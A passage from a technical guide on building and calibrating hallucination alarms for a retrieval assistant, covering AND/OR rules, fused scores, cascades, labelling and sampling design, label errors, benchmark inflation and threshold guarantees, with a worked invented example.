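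### All conditions or any condition

An OR rule suits scores that measure different faults, and Bedrock applies one to its grounding and relevance scores. In one of AWS's examples, a user asks for the capital of Japan and the source gives the capitals of both Japan and the UK. The response "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant, while "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded. A rule that blocked only responses with two low scores would let both through.

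The relevance check has its own AND rule. AWS scores a response in chunks and detects irrelevance only when every chunk fails, so a long response with one relevant sentence can pass. The operator can set each threshold between 0 and 0.99. For conversational uses of the less strict version, AWS suggests starting with 0.7 for both thresholds.

An OR rule's extra false alarms can outweigh its extra detections when one score is much weaker. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) tested a frontier-model judge and a separate automatic auditor on 720 model replies. The judge alone detected 71.6% of the bad replies and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the good ones. An OR rule raised detection to 88.0% but also raised the false alarm rate to 25.3%, and nearly all the false alarms came from the auditor. An AND rule detected 50.7% and raised no false alarms on 495 good replies.

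The OR rule's precision was 61% on that test, where almost a third of the replies were bad. At the invented base rate of 4%, the same error rates would give it a precision of 13%, compared with about 88% for the judge alone. An operator with few reviewers would do better to drop the auditor or use it only to rank the judge's alarms.

Repeating one unreliable check can also work as an OR rule. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran each of four versions of a checker three times. A single run found 36% to 41% of 59 confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Three independent runs would have found 73% to 80%, so the misses were close to random. These detection rates are probably too high because the human audit covered only questions that the checker had flagged, so the 59 exclude errors that every run missed.

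A vote is a compromise between AND and OR. In the same study, requiring at least three of the four versions to agree gave a detection rate of 64.4% and a precision of 50.7%. Voting works best when errors are random, as they were here, and it can't remove an error that most of the checks share.

### Thresholds set one at a time

Tuning each score separately and then joining the alarms can give the wrong result, even if both thresholds were right on their own. In the invented example, a low-confidence alarm has a precision of 7.7%, above the 5% needed to make a review worthwhile, so an operator with no other score should use it.

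Once the low-grounding alarm is running, though, the low-confidence alarm adds only unsure answers with good grounding. It raises 17,984 more alarms and catches 320 more unsupported answers, a precision of 1.8%. Reviewing these alarms costs 35,968 a day and saves 12,800. The operator should judge each threshold only on the cases where it changes the decision. These are the cases that the other score passes in an OR rule, or flags in an AND rule.

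Joining scores also changes the total false alarm rate. Suppose an operator allows false alarms on 8% of supported answers and sets the threshold on each of two independent scores to give that rate. The combined rate is then 15.4% under an OR rule and 0.64% under an AND rule. To get 8% overall with equal rates, the operator would need a rate of 4.1% on each score for the OR rule and 28.3% for the AND rule. Equal rates are rarely the best choice, since the more informative score should usually get a larger share of the allowed false alarms.

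A comparison between AND and OR is unfair if both rules keep the thresholds chosen for each score alone. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) set a threshold for each of two uncertainty scores by maximising its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. The scores alone had accuracies of 85.1% and 85.9%. Joining them with AND gave 83.5%, and joining them with OR gave 87.3%. But the AND rule flags only what both scores flag, so it needed looser thresholds. The test therefore doesn't show that OR is better for these scores.

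*Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) shows how much resetting the thresholds can help. Several AI agents each looked at the same room through a different camera and reported whether an object was there. When an OR rule combined their yes-or-no answers, the team reported an absent object as present 16.9% of the time with four cameras and 23.3% with eight, because each extra camera added another chance for a false alarm.

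The agents could instead send probabilities, which a "noisy-OR" formula combines as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

With four cameras, this lowered the false alarm rate to about 7% and the detection rate from 96.2% to 92.6%. The average of the detection rate and the share of absent objects correctly reported as absent rose from 89.6% to 92.7%. Using only the highest probability did equally well. This is the same as an OR rule with one shared threshold, since the highest probability exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one probability does. The improvement with four cameras therefore seems to come from a better threshold, and the formula for combining probabilities added little.

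### One fused score

Logistic regression is a common way to learn a fused score from labelled cases. It fits a weight for each score and converts the weighted sum into a probability. For the invented assistant, let g be 1 when grounding is low and 0 otherwise, and let u be 1 when confidence is low and 0 otherwise. The fitted equation would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.99 + 3.83g + 0.98u,

where p is the probability that the answer is unsupported. It reproduces the risks of all four groups, because independence within the unsupported and supported answers means that the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up. If the scores depended on each other, the equation might need another term for their combination.

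The weight on low confidence is positive, so the regression ranks unsure answers above confident ones with the same grounding. An operator who wants to review confident errors first should multiply the probability by the harm of each kind of error rather than reverse the weight's sign by hand, which would make the probability inaccurate.

When the scores are continuous, a fused score lets one compensate for the other. An AND rule does not flag a case that just misses one threshold, however suspicious the other score is, but a weighted sum can. This can also be a drawback, because high confidence may offset a poor grounding score and let the answer through. An operator who never wants that to happen can keep a fixed limit on the grounding score alongside the fused score.

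In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to combine an entropy-based score with the score from a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge and biomedical questions. On the general-knowledge questions, neither score was best for every model.

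| Model | Rank correlation of the two scores | AUROC, probe | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. No entropy threshold can separate these, but the wrong ones often had more suspicious probe scores. The combined score usually ranked the answers better than entropy alone and kept the error rate closer to a chosen target. On one set of biomedical questions, the combined methods could get Ministral's error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer, while entropy-based methods could not. The clearest exception was on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target.

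Phillips and colleagues trained the regression on the same cases as the probe, and the probe looks somewhat more reliable on those cases than it is on new ones. Their labels record whether a short answer was correct, so the results don't show how much combining confidence with grounding would help.

A weighted average can be enough when both scores measure how well the documents support the response. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) averaged two such scores on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, one from a detector trained to mark unsupported passages and one from a probe on a separate model that read the documents, the question and the response. The average had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for the detector alone and 0.894 for the probe alone.

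The weights had little effect on the ranking. Rathmayr and colleagues gave the detector 45% of the weight after trying different values on the test data, but equal weights lowered the AUROC by only 0.0004. The choice mattered more at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where it changed F1 from 0.804 to 0.820. F1 combines precision P and detection rate D as 2PD/(P + D). A small change in the weights shifts all the fused scores, so the threshold has to change too.

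The results also depend on how common unsupported text is. More than a third of the test responses contained it, but only about 10% of those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. On these two models' responses, the average had AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.872, and its F1 at the same threshold fell to between 0.56 and 0.58. An operator whose assistant rarely makes unsupported claims should expect results closer to these than to the overall figures.

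### One ranking or separate shares

An operator with a fixed number of reviews might reserve some for answers with low confidence and the rest for answers that look suspicious on another score. This two-stage rule is a form of OR, because an answer gets a review if it ranks badly enough on either score. On the financial questions, Wang compared the rule with a single ranking. The rule assigned some reviews to the answers that a classifier trained on four confidence measures ranked worst, and the rest to those that the probe ranked worst. Wang chose how to divide the reviews using half of the data and tested that division on the other half. The table gives the share of errors found by reviewing 20% of the answers.

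| Model | All errors: confidence | All errors: probe | All errors: two-stage | Confident errors: confidence | Confident errors: probe | Confident errors: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 45% | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 38% | 40% | 11% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 44% | 45% | 22% | 33% | 34% |

The models answered 30% to 40% of the questions wrongly, so even a perfect ranking would have found only 50% to 66% of the errors with this budget. The two-stage rule improved on the probe alone by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and chance could explain each of these gains. With a budget of 30%, the gain for Llama was 2.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 4.7). Wang concludes that ranking by the probe alone is the simplest rule to use.

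The two-stage rule found fewer of Llama's confident errors than the probe did. Llama made most of its errors when it was unsure, so the split that caught the most errors overall gave 80% of the budget to the confidence classifier. An operator who cares especially about confident errors has to include their extra harm when choosing the split, or the rule will favour whichever errors are easiest to find.

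Wang also trained a fused score on the probe and the confidence measures. It raised AUROC in five of six comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.030, and lowered it by 0.019 in the sixth. The gains are modest because the probe already contains much of the information in the confidence measures.

### Cascades

In the simplest cascade, a second check reads only the answers that a first score flags, and it can cancel alarms but not add any. This is an AND rule that saves computation. Suppose a stronger judge reads the invented assistant's 10,880 low-grounding answers and confirms 90% of the unsupported ones and 10% of the supported ones. That leaves 3,648 alarms, of which 2,880 are correct, so precision rises from 29.4% to 79%. At the price Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol, the judge would cost about $45 a day, compared with $410 if it read every answer.

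If the staff pick 3,000 of these alarms at random, they find about 2,370 unsupported answers, compared with 1,324 when they rank the low-grounding answers by confidence score. However, the detection rate falls from 80% to 72%, and no judge could raise it above 80%, because the 800 unsupported answers that pass the grounding score never reach the judge. The operator also has to measure the judge's error rates on flagged answers, which are likely to be harder to judge than typical ones, so a benchmark result may understate those rates.

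*MAM-AI* (2026) used such a cascade to count hallucinations in 2,989 answers from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The first detector, Lynx-70B, flagged almost everything that was wrong, but its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57 because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then classified the fault in each flagged answer, and only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This second check excluded faults that the researchers did not intend to count, which a stricter threshold on the first detector might not have done.

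The developers chose models from different families and considered this enough to avoid shared blind spots. But such models can still share them. Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol came from different companies and missed many of the same hallucinations. GPT-5 also never checked the answers that Lynx had passed, so it could not catch any hallucinations in them.

A more flexible cascade uses two thresholds on a first score that takes little compute. The monitor passes cases below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a second check that takes more compute. This check can add alarms as well as cancel them. Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, with a probe as the first score and a language model as the second check. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 8% of the cases, the cascade's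 weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade with Flash beat Flash alone while using roughly a fiftieth of the compute. Choosing the cascade's two thresholds independently allows better results than placing them at equal distances from the probe's usual threshold. Sending more cases to the language model reduced the error up to a point and then increased it, evidently because the probe was more accurate on some clear cases. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

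A cascade can go wrong if it puts scores from different checks into one list. Rathmayr and colleagues tried replacing the detector's score with the probe's for uncertain responses only. The AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029 over the detector alone, but F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 even at the best threshold, because the same score could mean a different risk depending on which check produced it. Averaging both scores for every response avoided the problem. An operator who can't run both checks on every response can convert each score to a calibrated probability or give each check its own threshold.

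### Two cut-offs for three actions

A single score can also choose between more than two actions. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, describes a system in which AI agents investigate computer failures and write a report. A judge sorts the report's claims into grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary, meaning claims that add a compatible perspective. The grounding score is

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K),

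where G, U, X and K are the total weights of the claims in these four classes, in that order, and ρ sets how heavily contradictions count. Claims backed by a tool's output have more weight than the model's own inferences.

The system sends out any report that scores at least 0.80. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, it rewrites the report from the same evidence, which takes one more model call. Below 0.65, it changes the plan and investigates again, which typically takes ten to a hundred times as much compute as a rewrite. With a single cut-off at 0.80, it would have to repeat the investigation even when only the wording needed fixing.

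Kamelhar advises calibrating the cut-offs together with the weights, and the tests show why. Lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0 on the same 50 claims from a fact-checking benchmark, with the same cut-offs, raised the number of reports sent out from 16 to 18 and cut the rewrites from 2 to 0.

When ρ is 0.5, the formula also has the odd effect of penalizing a contradicted claim less than an ungrounded one. If a report has three grounded claims and one ungrounded claim, all of equal weight, its score is 3/4, or 0.75, and the system rewrites it. If the fourth claim contradicts the evidence instead, the score is 3/3.5, or 0.86, and the system releases it. An operator who considers contradictions worse than missing support can't correct this with ρ, because GSAR caps ρ at 1, where the two faults count equally.

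In tests with one claim per report, the system chose to rewrite in only 2 of 50 cases with one judge and 8 of 200 with another. A report with one claim tends to score close to 0 or 1. Rewrites were more common when reports contained several claims and deliberate errors.

The invented assistant has a similar gap. Suppose an automatic rewrite costs 0.5 and halves the risk that an answer is unsupported, while a human review still costs 2. For an answer with risk p, the average cost is 40p for passing it, 0.5 + 20p for rewriting it, and 2 for reviewing it. Rewriting has the lowest average cost when p is between 2.5% and 7.5%, but none of the four groups has a risk in that range. Rewriting would become useful only with finer scores that separate the answers within each group.

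## Collecting and splitting the labelled cases

A real operator has to estimate the risk in each group, which we made up for the example assistant, from labelled cases. These are answers that someone has compared with their source passages. The operator uses the labels to train any fused score, choose the thresholds and measure the finished alarm's errors, so mistakes in the labels affect every later step.

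### A labelling rule

Labellers should judge whether an answer is supported separately from whether it is true and how it sounds. If they mark answers as bad for sounding hesitant, a detector can do well just by flagging answers that already admit doubt. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had published papers on hallucination. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

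A short rule for the invented assistant could be:

1. Read only the question, the answer and the passages that the assistant received, without looking at any scores.
2. Split the answer into claims. Ignore greetings, questions and statements such as "I couldn't find this".
3. Mark a claim as supported if the passages state it or if it follows from them by ordinary reasoning or arithmetic. Otherwise mark it as unsupported, even if you know it is true.
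4. Mark the answer as unsupported if it has at least one unsupported claim.
5. In separate columns, record whether each unsupported claim is true, false or unknown, and whether the answer expresses doubt.

In the earlier example, the assistant answered that the laptop warranty lasts "three years, or five if you register the machine", but the passage mentions only the three years. If the manufacturer does offer the extra two, the labeller marks the answer as unsupported, its second claim as true, and its tone as confident. If the assistant had written "possibly five", only the tone label would change.

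Other claims are harder to label because a reader needs outside knowledge to connect them to the source. In an example from Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Only someone who knows that the winner gets a green jacket can see the connection. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate class, defined by

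D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s,

where s is the sentence, D is the document, E is outside knowledge, and ⊨ means "logically implies". Of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% fell into this class. About 15% contradicted the document or had no support even with outside knowledge. Counting the separate class as unsupported, as the rule above does, would raise the share of unsupported sentences from 15% to 24%. An operator who prefers to allow some common knowledge should write down what is allowed, or each labeller will decide differently.

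The rule requires a label on every claim because people who judge a whole text at once tend to overlook isolated errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models check every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. In one benchmark, each of the five models flagged a sentence as unfaithful in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, compared with 2% to 14% in the other three. An annotator then reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed 61 as unfaithful.

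### Sampling when bad answers are rare

A random sample of 1,000 of the invented assistant's answers would contain only about 40 unsupported ones. The operator can find more for the same effort by sampling suspicious-looking answers more heavily. Each case then needs a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that the weighted sample represents the whole day's traffic.

| Group (invented assistant) | Answers that day | Labelled | Weight | Unsupported in sample | Supported in sample |
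|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low grounding | 10,880 | 340 | 32 | 100 | 240 |
| Good grounding | 89,120 | 1,114 | 80 | 10 | 1,104 |

The 100 unsupported answers with low grounding represent 3,200 answers, and the ten with good grounding represent 800, so the low-grounding alarm detects 80% of unsupported answers. Its 240 false alarms, each with a weight of 32, represent 7,680 of the 96,000 supported answers, a false alarm rate of 8%. Without the weights, the detection rate would appear to be 91% and the false alarm rate 18%. The sample counts match the invented rates exactly, but real counts would vary by chance.

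Leaving out the weights can cause much larger errors when bad cases are very rare. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a money-laundering benchmark, contains one illicit case for every two legitimate ones. A detector that flags everything has a precision of 33.3% on this sample but 0.123% on the full data. Weighting the sample recovers the lower figure.

Compared with a random sample of 1,454 answers, the invented design cuts the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from 0.7 to 0.3 percentage points for the false alarm rate and from 3.6 to 2.5 points for precision. The standard error of the detection rate stays at about 5 points because it depends mainly on the ten missed answers, each of which represents 80 answers.

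Measuring misses better requires dividing the answers that pass into finer groups and labelling more cases in the groups where a miss is most likely. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), the spread of the estimated detection rate fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 when 60 cases were drawn from each of ten score bands. The spread of the estimated precision fell only from 0.045 to 0.036.

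Pinterest draws a weighted sample every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks a policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, make the chance of drawing an item proportional to

C(s + ε),

where C is the item's number of views, s its risk score and ε a small constant. The constant gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a group that the operator never samples. The risk score decides only which items get a label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in the same way, to divide its answers into groups for random sampling.

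Very unequal weights waste labels. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size,

(Σa)² / Σa²,

where a is the weight of each case. For the 1,454 invented cases it is 1,337. If the operator had labelled 1,400 answers with low grounding and only 54 others, it would be 68.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides cases into groups and draws the suspicious cases within each group more often. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate of the error rate with about a ninth of the mean squared error of a random sample. On a breast cancer dataset, drawing by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups made it clearly better. But on another set of digits, drawing by score alone worked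 best, so an operator can't assume that combining the two is always best.

### Training, calibration and test sets

An operator who trains a fused score needs three separate sets of labelled cases: a training set for the score, a calibration set for choosing the thresholds, and a test set for checking or certifying the finished rule. Each step needs fresh cases because a fused score and its thresholds tend to perform better on the cases used to train or choose them than on new ones. If the rule applies thresholds directly to existing scores, the operator doesn't need the training set.

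If the invented operator uses half of the labelled cases for training, a quarter for choosing the thresholds and a quarter for the test, only about 27 of the 110 unsupported answers would fall in each of the last two sets. That may be too few for the guarantee the operator wants. Each case keeps its sampling weight, whichever set it goes into.

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce training cases. For example, it can divide them into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. Wang used a second round of cross-validation inside the training data when combining a probe with confidence measures. This kept the combined classifier from learning from the probe's scores on cases used to train the probe.

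Cases that share a document, conversation or task need to go into the same set. One of Wang's benchmarks has 1,138 questions about only 278 documents, so a random split would put questions about the same document in both the training and test sets. Wang found that this inflated AUROC by up to 0.03, about as much as the largest gain from the fused score in that study. Wang also calculated the uncertainty of each result by resampling whole documents, because errors tend to cluster in answers about the same document.

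An answer from the invented assistant may use several documents, which makes grouping harder. The operator can assign each document to a set and then leave out answers that use documents from different sets. If this removes many answers, the rest no longer represent the traffic, and it is better to assign documents that are often used together to the same set.

### Label errors and a 1% target

Wang's labels came from a program that compared the model's number with the benchmark's. To check them, Wang had GPT-5.4-mini regrade 120 answers. It agreed with the program on 54 of the 60 answers marked correct and 56 of the 60 marked wrong. Some of the disagreements came from ambiguous conventions that GPT-5.4-mini applied inconsistently. Wang estimates from this check that 4% to 6% of the labels are wrong, about equally in both directions.

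An error rate of this size makes it very hard to measure a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose that 5% of the answers labelled "supported" are really unsupported. An alarm that catches 80% of unsupported answers and never flags a supported one has a true false alarm rate of zero, but its measured rate would be 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. To get the measured rate down to 1%, the operator would have to make the alarm less sensitive, until it caught at most 20% of unsupported answers.

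A 5% labelling error rate in both directions has this effect when the sample contains equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. In a random sample of 10,000 of the invented assistant's answers, only 20 of the 400 unsupported answers would have the wrong label, and an actual false alarm rate of 1% would appear as 1.2%. But 480 supported answers would be wrongly labelled "unsupported", more than the 380 correctly given that label, so an actual detection rate of 80% would appear as 36%.

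The same errors would make the base rate look like 8.6% instead of 4%. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction,

b = (m − f) / (r − f),

where b is the true base rate, m is the measured one, r is the share of bad cases that labellers recognise, and f is the share of good cases that they wrongly mark as bad. Here it gives (8.6 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 4%. The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which labels are wrong, so it can't repair a threshold chosen on them.

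Someone has to look again at the doubtful cases. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used language models to pick out 344 suspect labels from 1,749 across 14 fact-checking benchmarks. People reviewed these and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the whole collection. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved one specialised checker from second to fifth place among nine models.

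These counts are minimums, because nobody reviewed the labels that the models accepted. Correcting only the labels that a model disputes also makes the data agree better with that model, so Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had searched for errors. An operator should have people recheck a random sample of the undisputed labels.

### Language models as labellers

Seo and colleagues' reviewers took about four minutes per case. At that speed, one person would need about 97 hours to label the 1,454 invented cases. Dobi and colleagues use a language model instead, which they say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before relying on it for a new policy, they compare its labels with the majority vote of three people, and afterwards they keep checking a random sample of its labels.

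An operator should measure a labelling model's errors separately on supported and unsupported answers. When bad cases are rare, overall agreement can be high even if the model misses all of them. A labeller that marked every answer as supported would agree with a perfect one on 96% of the invented assistant's answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 short answers. The model identified 96% of the hallucinations, but only 74% of the answers it labelled as hallucinations were hallucinations. The 200 answers were harder to label than usual because the sample included many on which the model and a word-overlap measure disagreed.

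The check should include true claims that the sources do not contain. When a sentence needed outside knowledge, the models that Ding and colleagues tested mostly marked it as supported, which would be an error under the invented assistant's rule. Small error rates on single sentences also add up over a whole answer. The best of the five models in *Averaging Bias* disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. If a model had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each supported sentence, it would reject 27% of fully supported three-sentence answers.

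The model that labels the cases should not also supply the grounding score. If it did, the alarm would seem to work well even on answers the model misjudged, because the score and the label would contain the same mistake.

Disagreement between two judge models can prove that at least one is unreliable, even without true labels. Suppose two judges label the same 1,000 answers, and the operator requires each to label correctly at least 90% of the unsupported answers and 90% of the supported ones. Judge A flags 40 answers as unsupported and judge B flags 300. Let u be the unknown number of unsupported answers. To meet the requirement, A must flag at least 0.9u answers, so u can be at most 44. B can flag at most u + 0.1(1,000 − u), so u must be at least 223. No value of u fits both limits, so at least one judge fails the requirement.

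Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, developed this method and demonstrated it on 25 comparisons between chatbot answers. Checking every possible mix of correct verdicts showed that two judges could not both be right more than half the time on each kind of verdict. The method never raises a false alarm, provided each case has a correct verdict, but it can't identify which judge is at fault. It also can't detect errors that both judges share, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Human labels are still needed to identify the faulty judge and to detect shared errors.

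### Why benchmark results look too good

Public benchmarks could save an operator some labelling, but many make detectors look better than they are. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the model's prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.96, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

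Two probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, where the model wrote its own answers. The word comparison reached 0.77 there, so the wording of the answers may explain part of the probes' result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their table includes values of 0.39 and 0.78. Parchiev and colleagues trained probes that scored higher than any of these on the same benchmark, so such methods can do well on it.

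The labelling method can also inflate results. Many studies label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is too low. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right. A detector that responds only to length can therefore seem to detect hallucinations.

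On Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, a confidence score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. This is a drop of 31%, which *The Illusion of Progress* reports as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Some results improved with the better labels from GPT-4o-mini. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, the same score's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

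Length remained a strong signal even with GPT-4o-mini's labels. The average length of several answers to the same question detected Mistral's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. An operator should therefore test answer length and word overlap with the documents as detectors on the labelled cases. If a more elaborate score hardly beats them, it may be measuring little else. The cases should be answers that the assistant gave to real questions, since the artificial errors in Sinha's study were far easier to detect than realistic ones.

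## Computing the thresholds

Once the calibration set has scores and labels, the operator can search for thresholds without running any model again. For each pair of candidate thresholds, one for confidence and one for grounding, a program counts the unsupported and supported answers that the rule would have flagged and applies the sampling weights. It then keeps the best pair. With 20 candidate values for each score, it compares 400 pairs. If the operator wants a guarantee that false alarms on new answers will stay below a limit, the thresholds need a safety margin, which grows with the number of pairs tried.

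### What the search should optimise

Operators usually choose thresholds that give the highest F1, the lowest cost, or the highest detection rate within the alarm budget. In the invented example, flagging every answer with low grounding has the highest F1 (0.43) and the lowest cost. F1 is 0.38 when the rule flags only answers that are both unsure and low in grounding, and 0.21 when it flags answers that meet either condition. If the budget is 3,000 alarms a day, only the rule that requires both conditions fits, although it detects just 32% of the unsupported answers. If the budget instead allows false alarms on 30% of supported answers, the rule that requires either condition has the highest detection rate, at 88%.

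F1 is popular because it requires no cost estimates, but it implies a view about costs anyway. If an alarm flags A answers, T of them correctly, and there are B bad answers in total, the earlier formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2T / (A + B).

Flagging another group of answers raises F1 only if the share of unsupported answers in that group is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.43, more than 21.5% of the group would have to be unsupported. Under the invented costs, a review is worthwhile at 5%. With finer scores, a threshold chosen to maximize F1 would therefore leave many answers unflagged that the operator would want to review.

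A search for the lowest cost avoids this problem. It adds up the cost of reviews and misses for each pair of thresholds, so it works even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities. A search within an alarm budget suits an operator who can't put a price on a missed answer but knows how many alarms the staff can handle. But it uses up a generous budget whether or not the last alarms are worth raising. With the 30% budget, it would choose the OR rule, although raising alarms on low grounding alone costs much less.

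Many tools set the threshold to 0.5 by default. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives an example where this default fails. A model scores every failure 0.40 and every good case 0.10, so a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 catches nothing. Even for a calibrated probability, the best threshold depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. In the invented example with four groups, the riskiest group has a 45.5% chance of being unsupported, so an alarm set at a calibrated probability of 0.5 would never go off.

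Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. They wanted an automatic alarm to have both precision and a detection rate of at least 80%, and three models had thresholds that met both requirements. Among such thresholds, they recommend choosing the one with the highest F1 and measuring the result with five-fold cross-validation. If no threshold qualifies, they say the operator should report this and leave the requirements unchanged.

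### Two guarantees for a single threshold

The pair of thresholds that performs best on the calibration set does so partly by luck. If the set contains only 27 unsupported answers, each one changes the measured detection rate by 3.7 percentage points, even when all answers have equal weight. A rule with a measured false alarm rate of exactly 5% is also about as likely to exceed 5% on new answers as to stay below it. Choosing the best of 400 pairs makes it more likely that the chosen pair will perform worse on new answers than it did on the calibration set.

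Schirmer and colleagues compare two ways of adding a safety margin for an alarm with one threshold. In both, the alarm goes off when a score falls below the threshold τ, so raising τ can only add alarms. The operator needs n good cases and a limit ε on the false alarm rate.

Conformal risk control limits the average false alarm rate. It picks the highest τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

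where R(τ) is the false alarm rate on the n good cases. If the alarm goes off on k of them, this simplifies to

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The formula adds one imaginary good case and counts it as a false alarm. With 199 good cases and a limit of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 10, so the threshold may cause up to 9 false alarms among the 199. This keeps the chance of a false alarm on a new good case within 5%, because its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks among the old and new scores, and the alarm goes off only if it has one of the lowest ten.

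This average is over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If no scores are tied, a threshold that causes 9 false alarms in 199 calibration cases has an actual false alarm rate above 5% for about 46% of calibration sets. For one set in twenty, the actual rate is nearly 8% or higher.

The other method uses an upper confidence bound, which limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set. It picks the highest τ for which

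U(τ) ≤ ε,

where U(τ) is a bound that the true false alarm rate exceeds with probability at most δ. For a yes-or-no alarm, the operator can calculate this exactly from the binomial distribution. A threshold with k false alarms passes if

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer false alarms if the true rate were exactly ε. With 199 good cases, a limit of 5% and δ = 5%, this chance is 2.7% for four false alarms and 6.4% for five, so the threshold may cause only four.

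Thresholds chosen to meet this stronger guarantee have an actual false alarm rate of 2.5% on average, half of what the operator was willing to accept, and the alarm will also miss more bad answers. Schirmer and colleagues instead use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also works for losses between 0 and 1. It is stricter for a yes-or-no alarm and would allow only three false alarms in this example.

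These formulas assume that the good cases are independent random draws from the traffic that the alarm will monitor. A random sample of about 207 of the invented assistant's answers would contain about 199 supported ones. A sample that overrepresents suspicious answers, like the one described earlier, needs a bound designed for weighted cases.

The operator can instead limit missed answers by applying the same formulas to the bad cases and choosing the lowest τ that passes. Suppose the operator of the invented assistant wants to detect at least 80% of unsupported answers and has a random sample of 27 of them. Conformal risk control allows four misses, while the exact binomial bound at 95% allows only one. This guarantee takes far more labelling than one on false alarms because random sampling finds bad cases slowly.

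### How the guarantees performed

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step, and the alarm went off at the first step whose score fell below the threshold. The researchers counted any alarm in a correct solution as a false alarm. Because they counted false alarms per solution rather than per step, the calibration automatically allowed for the repeated checks within each solution.

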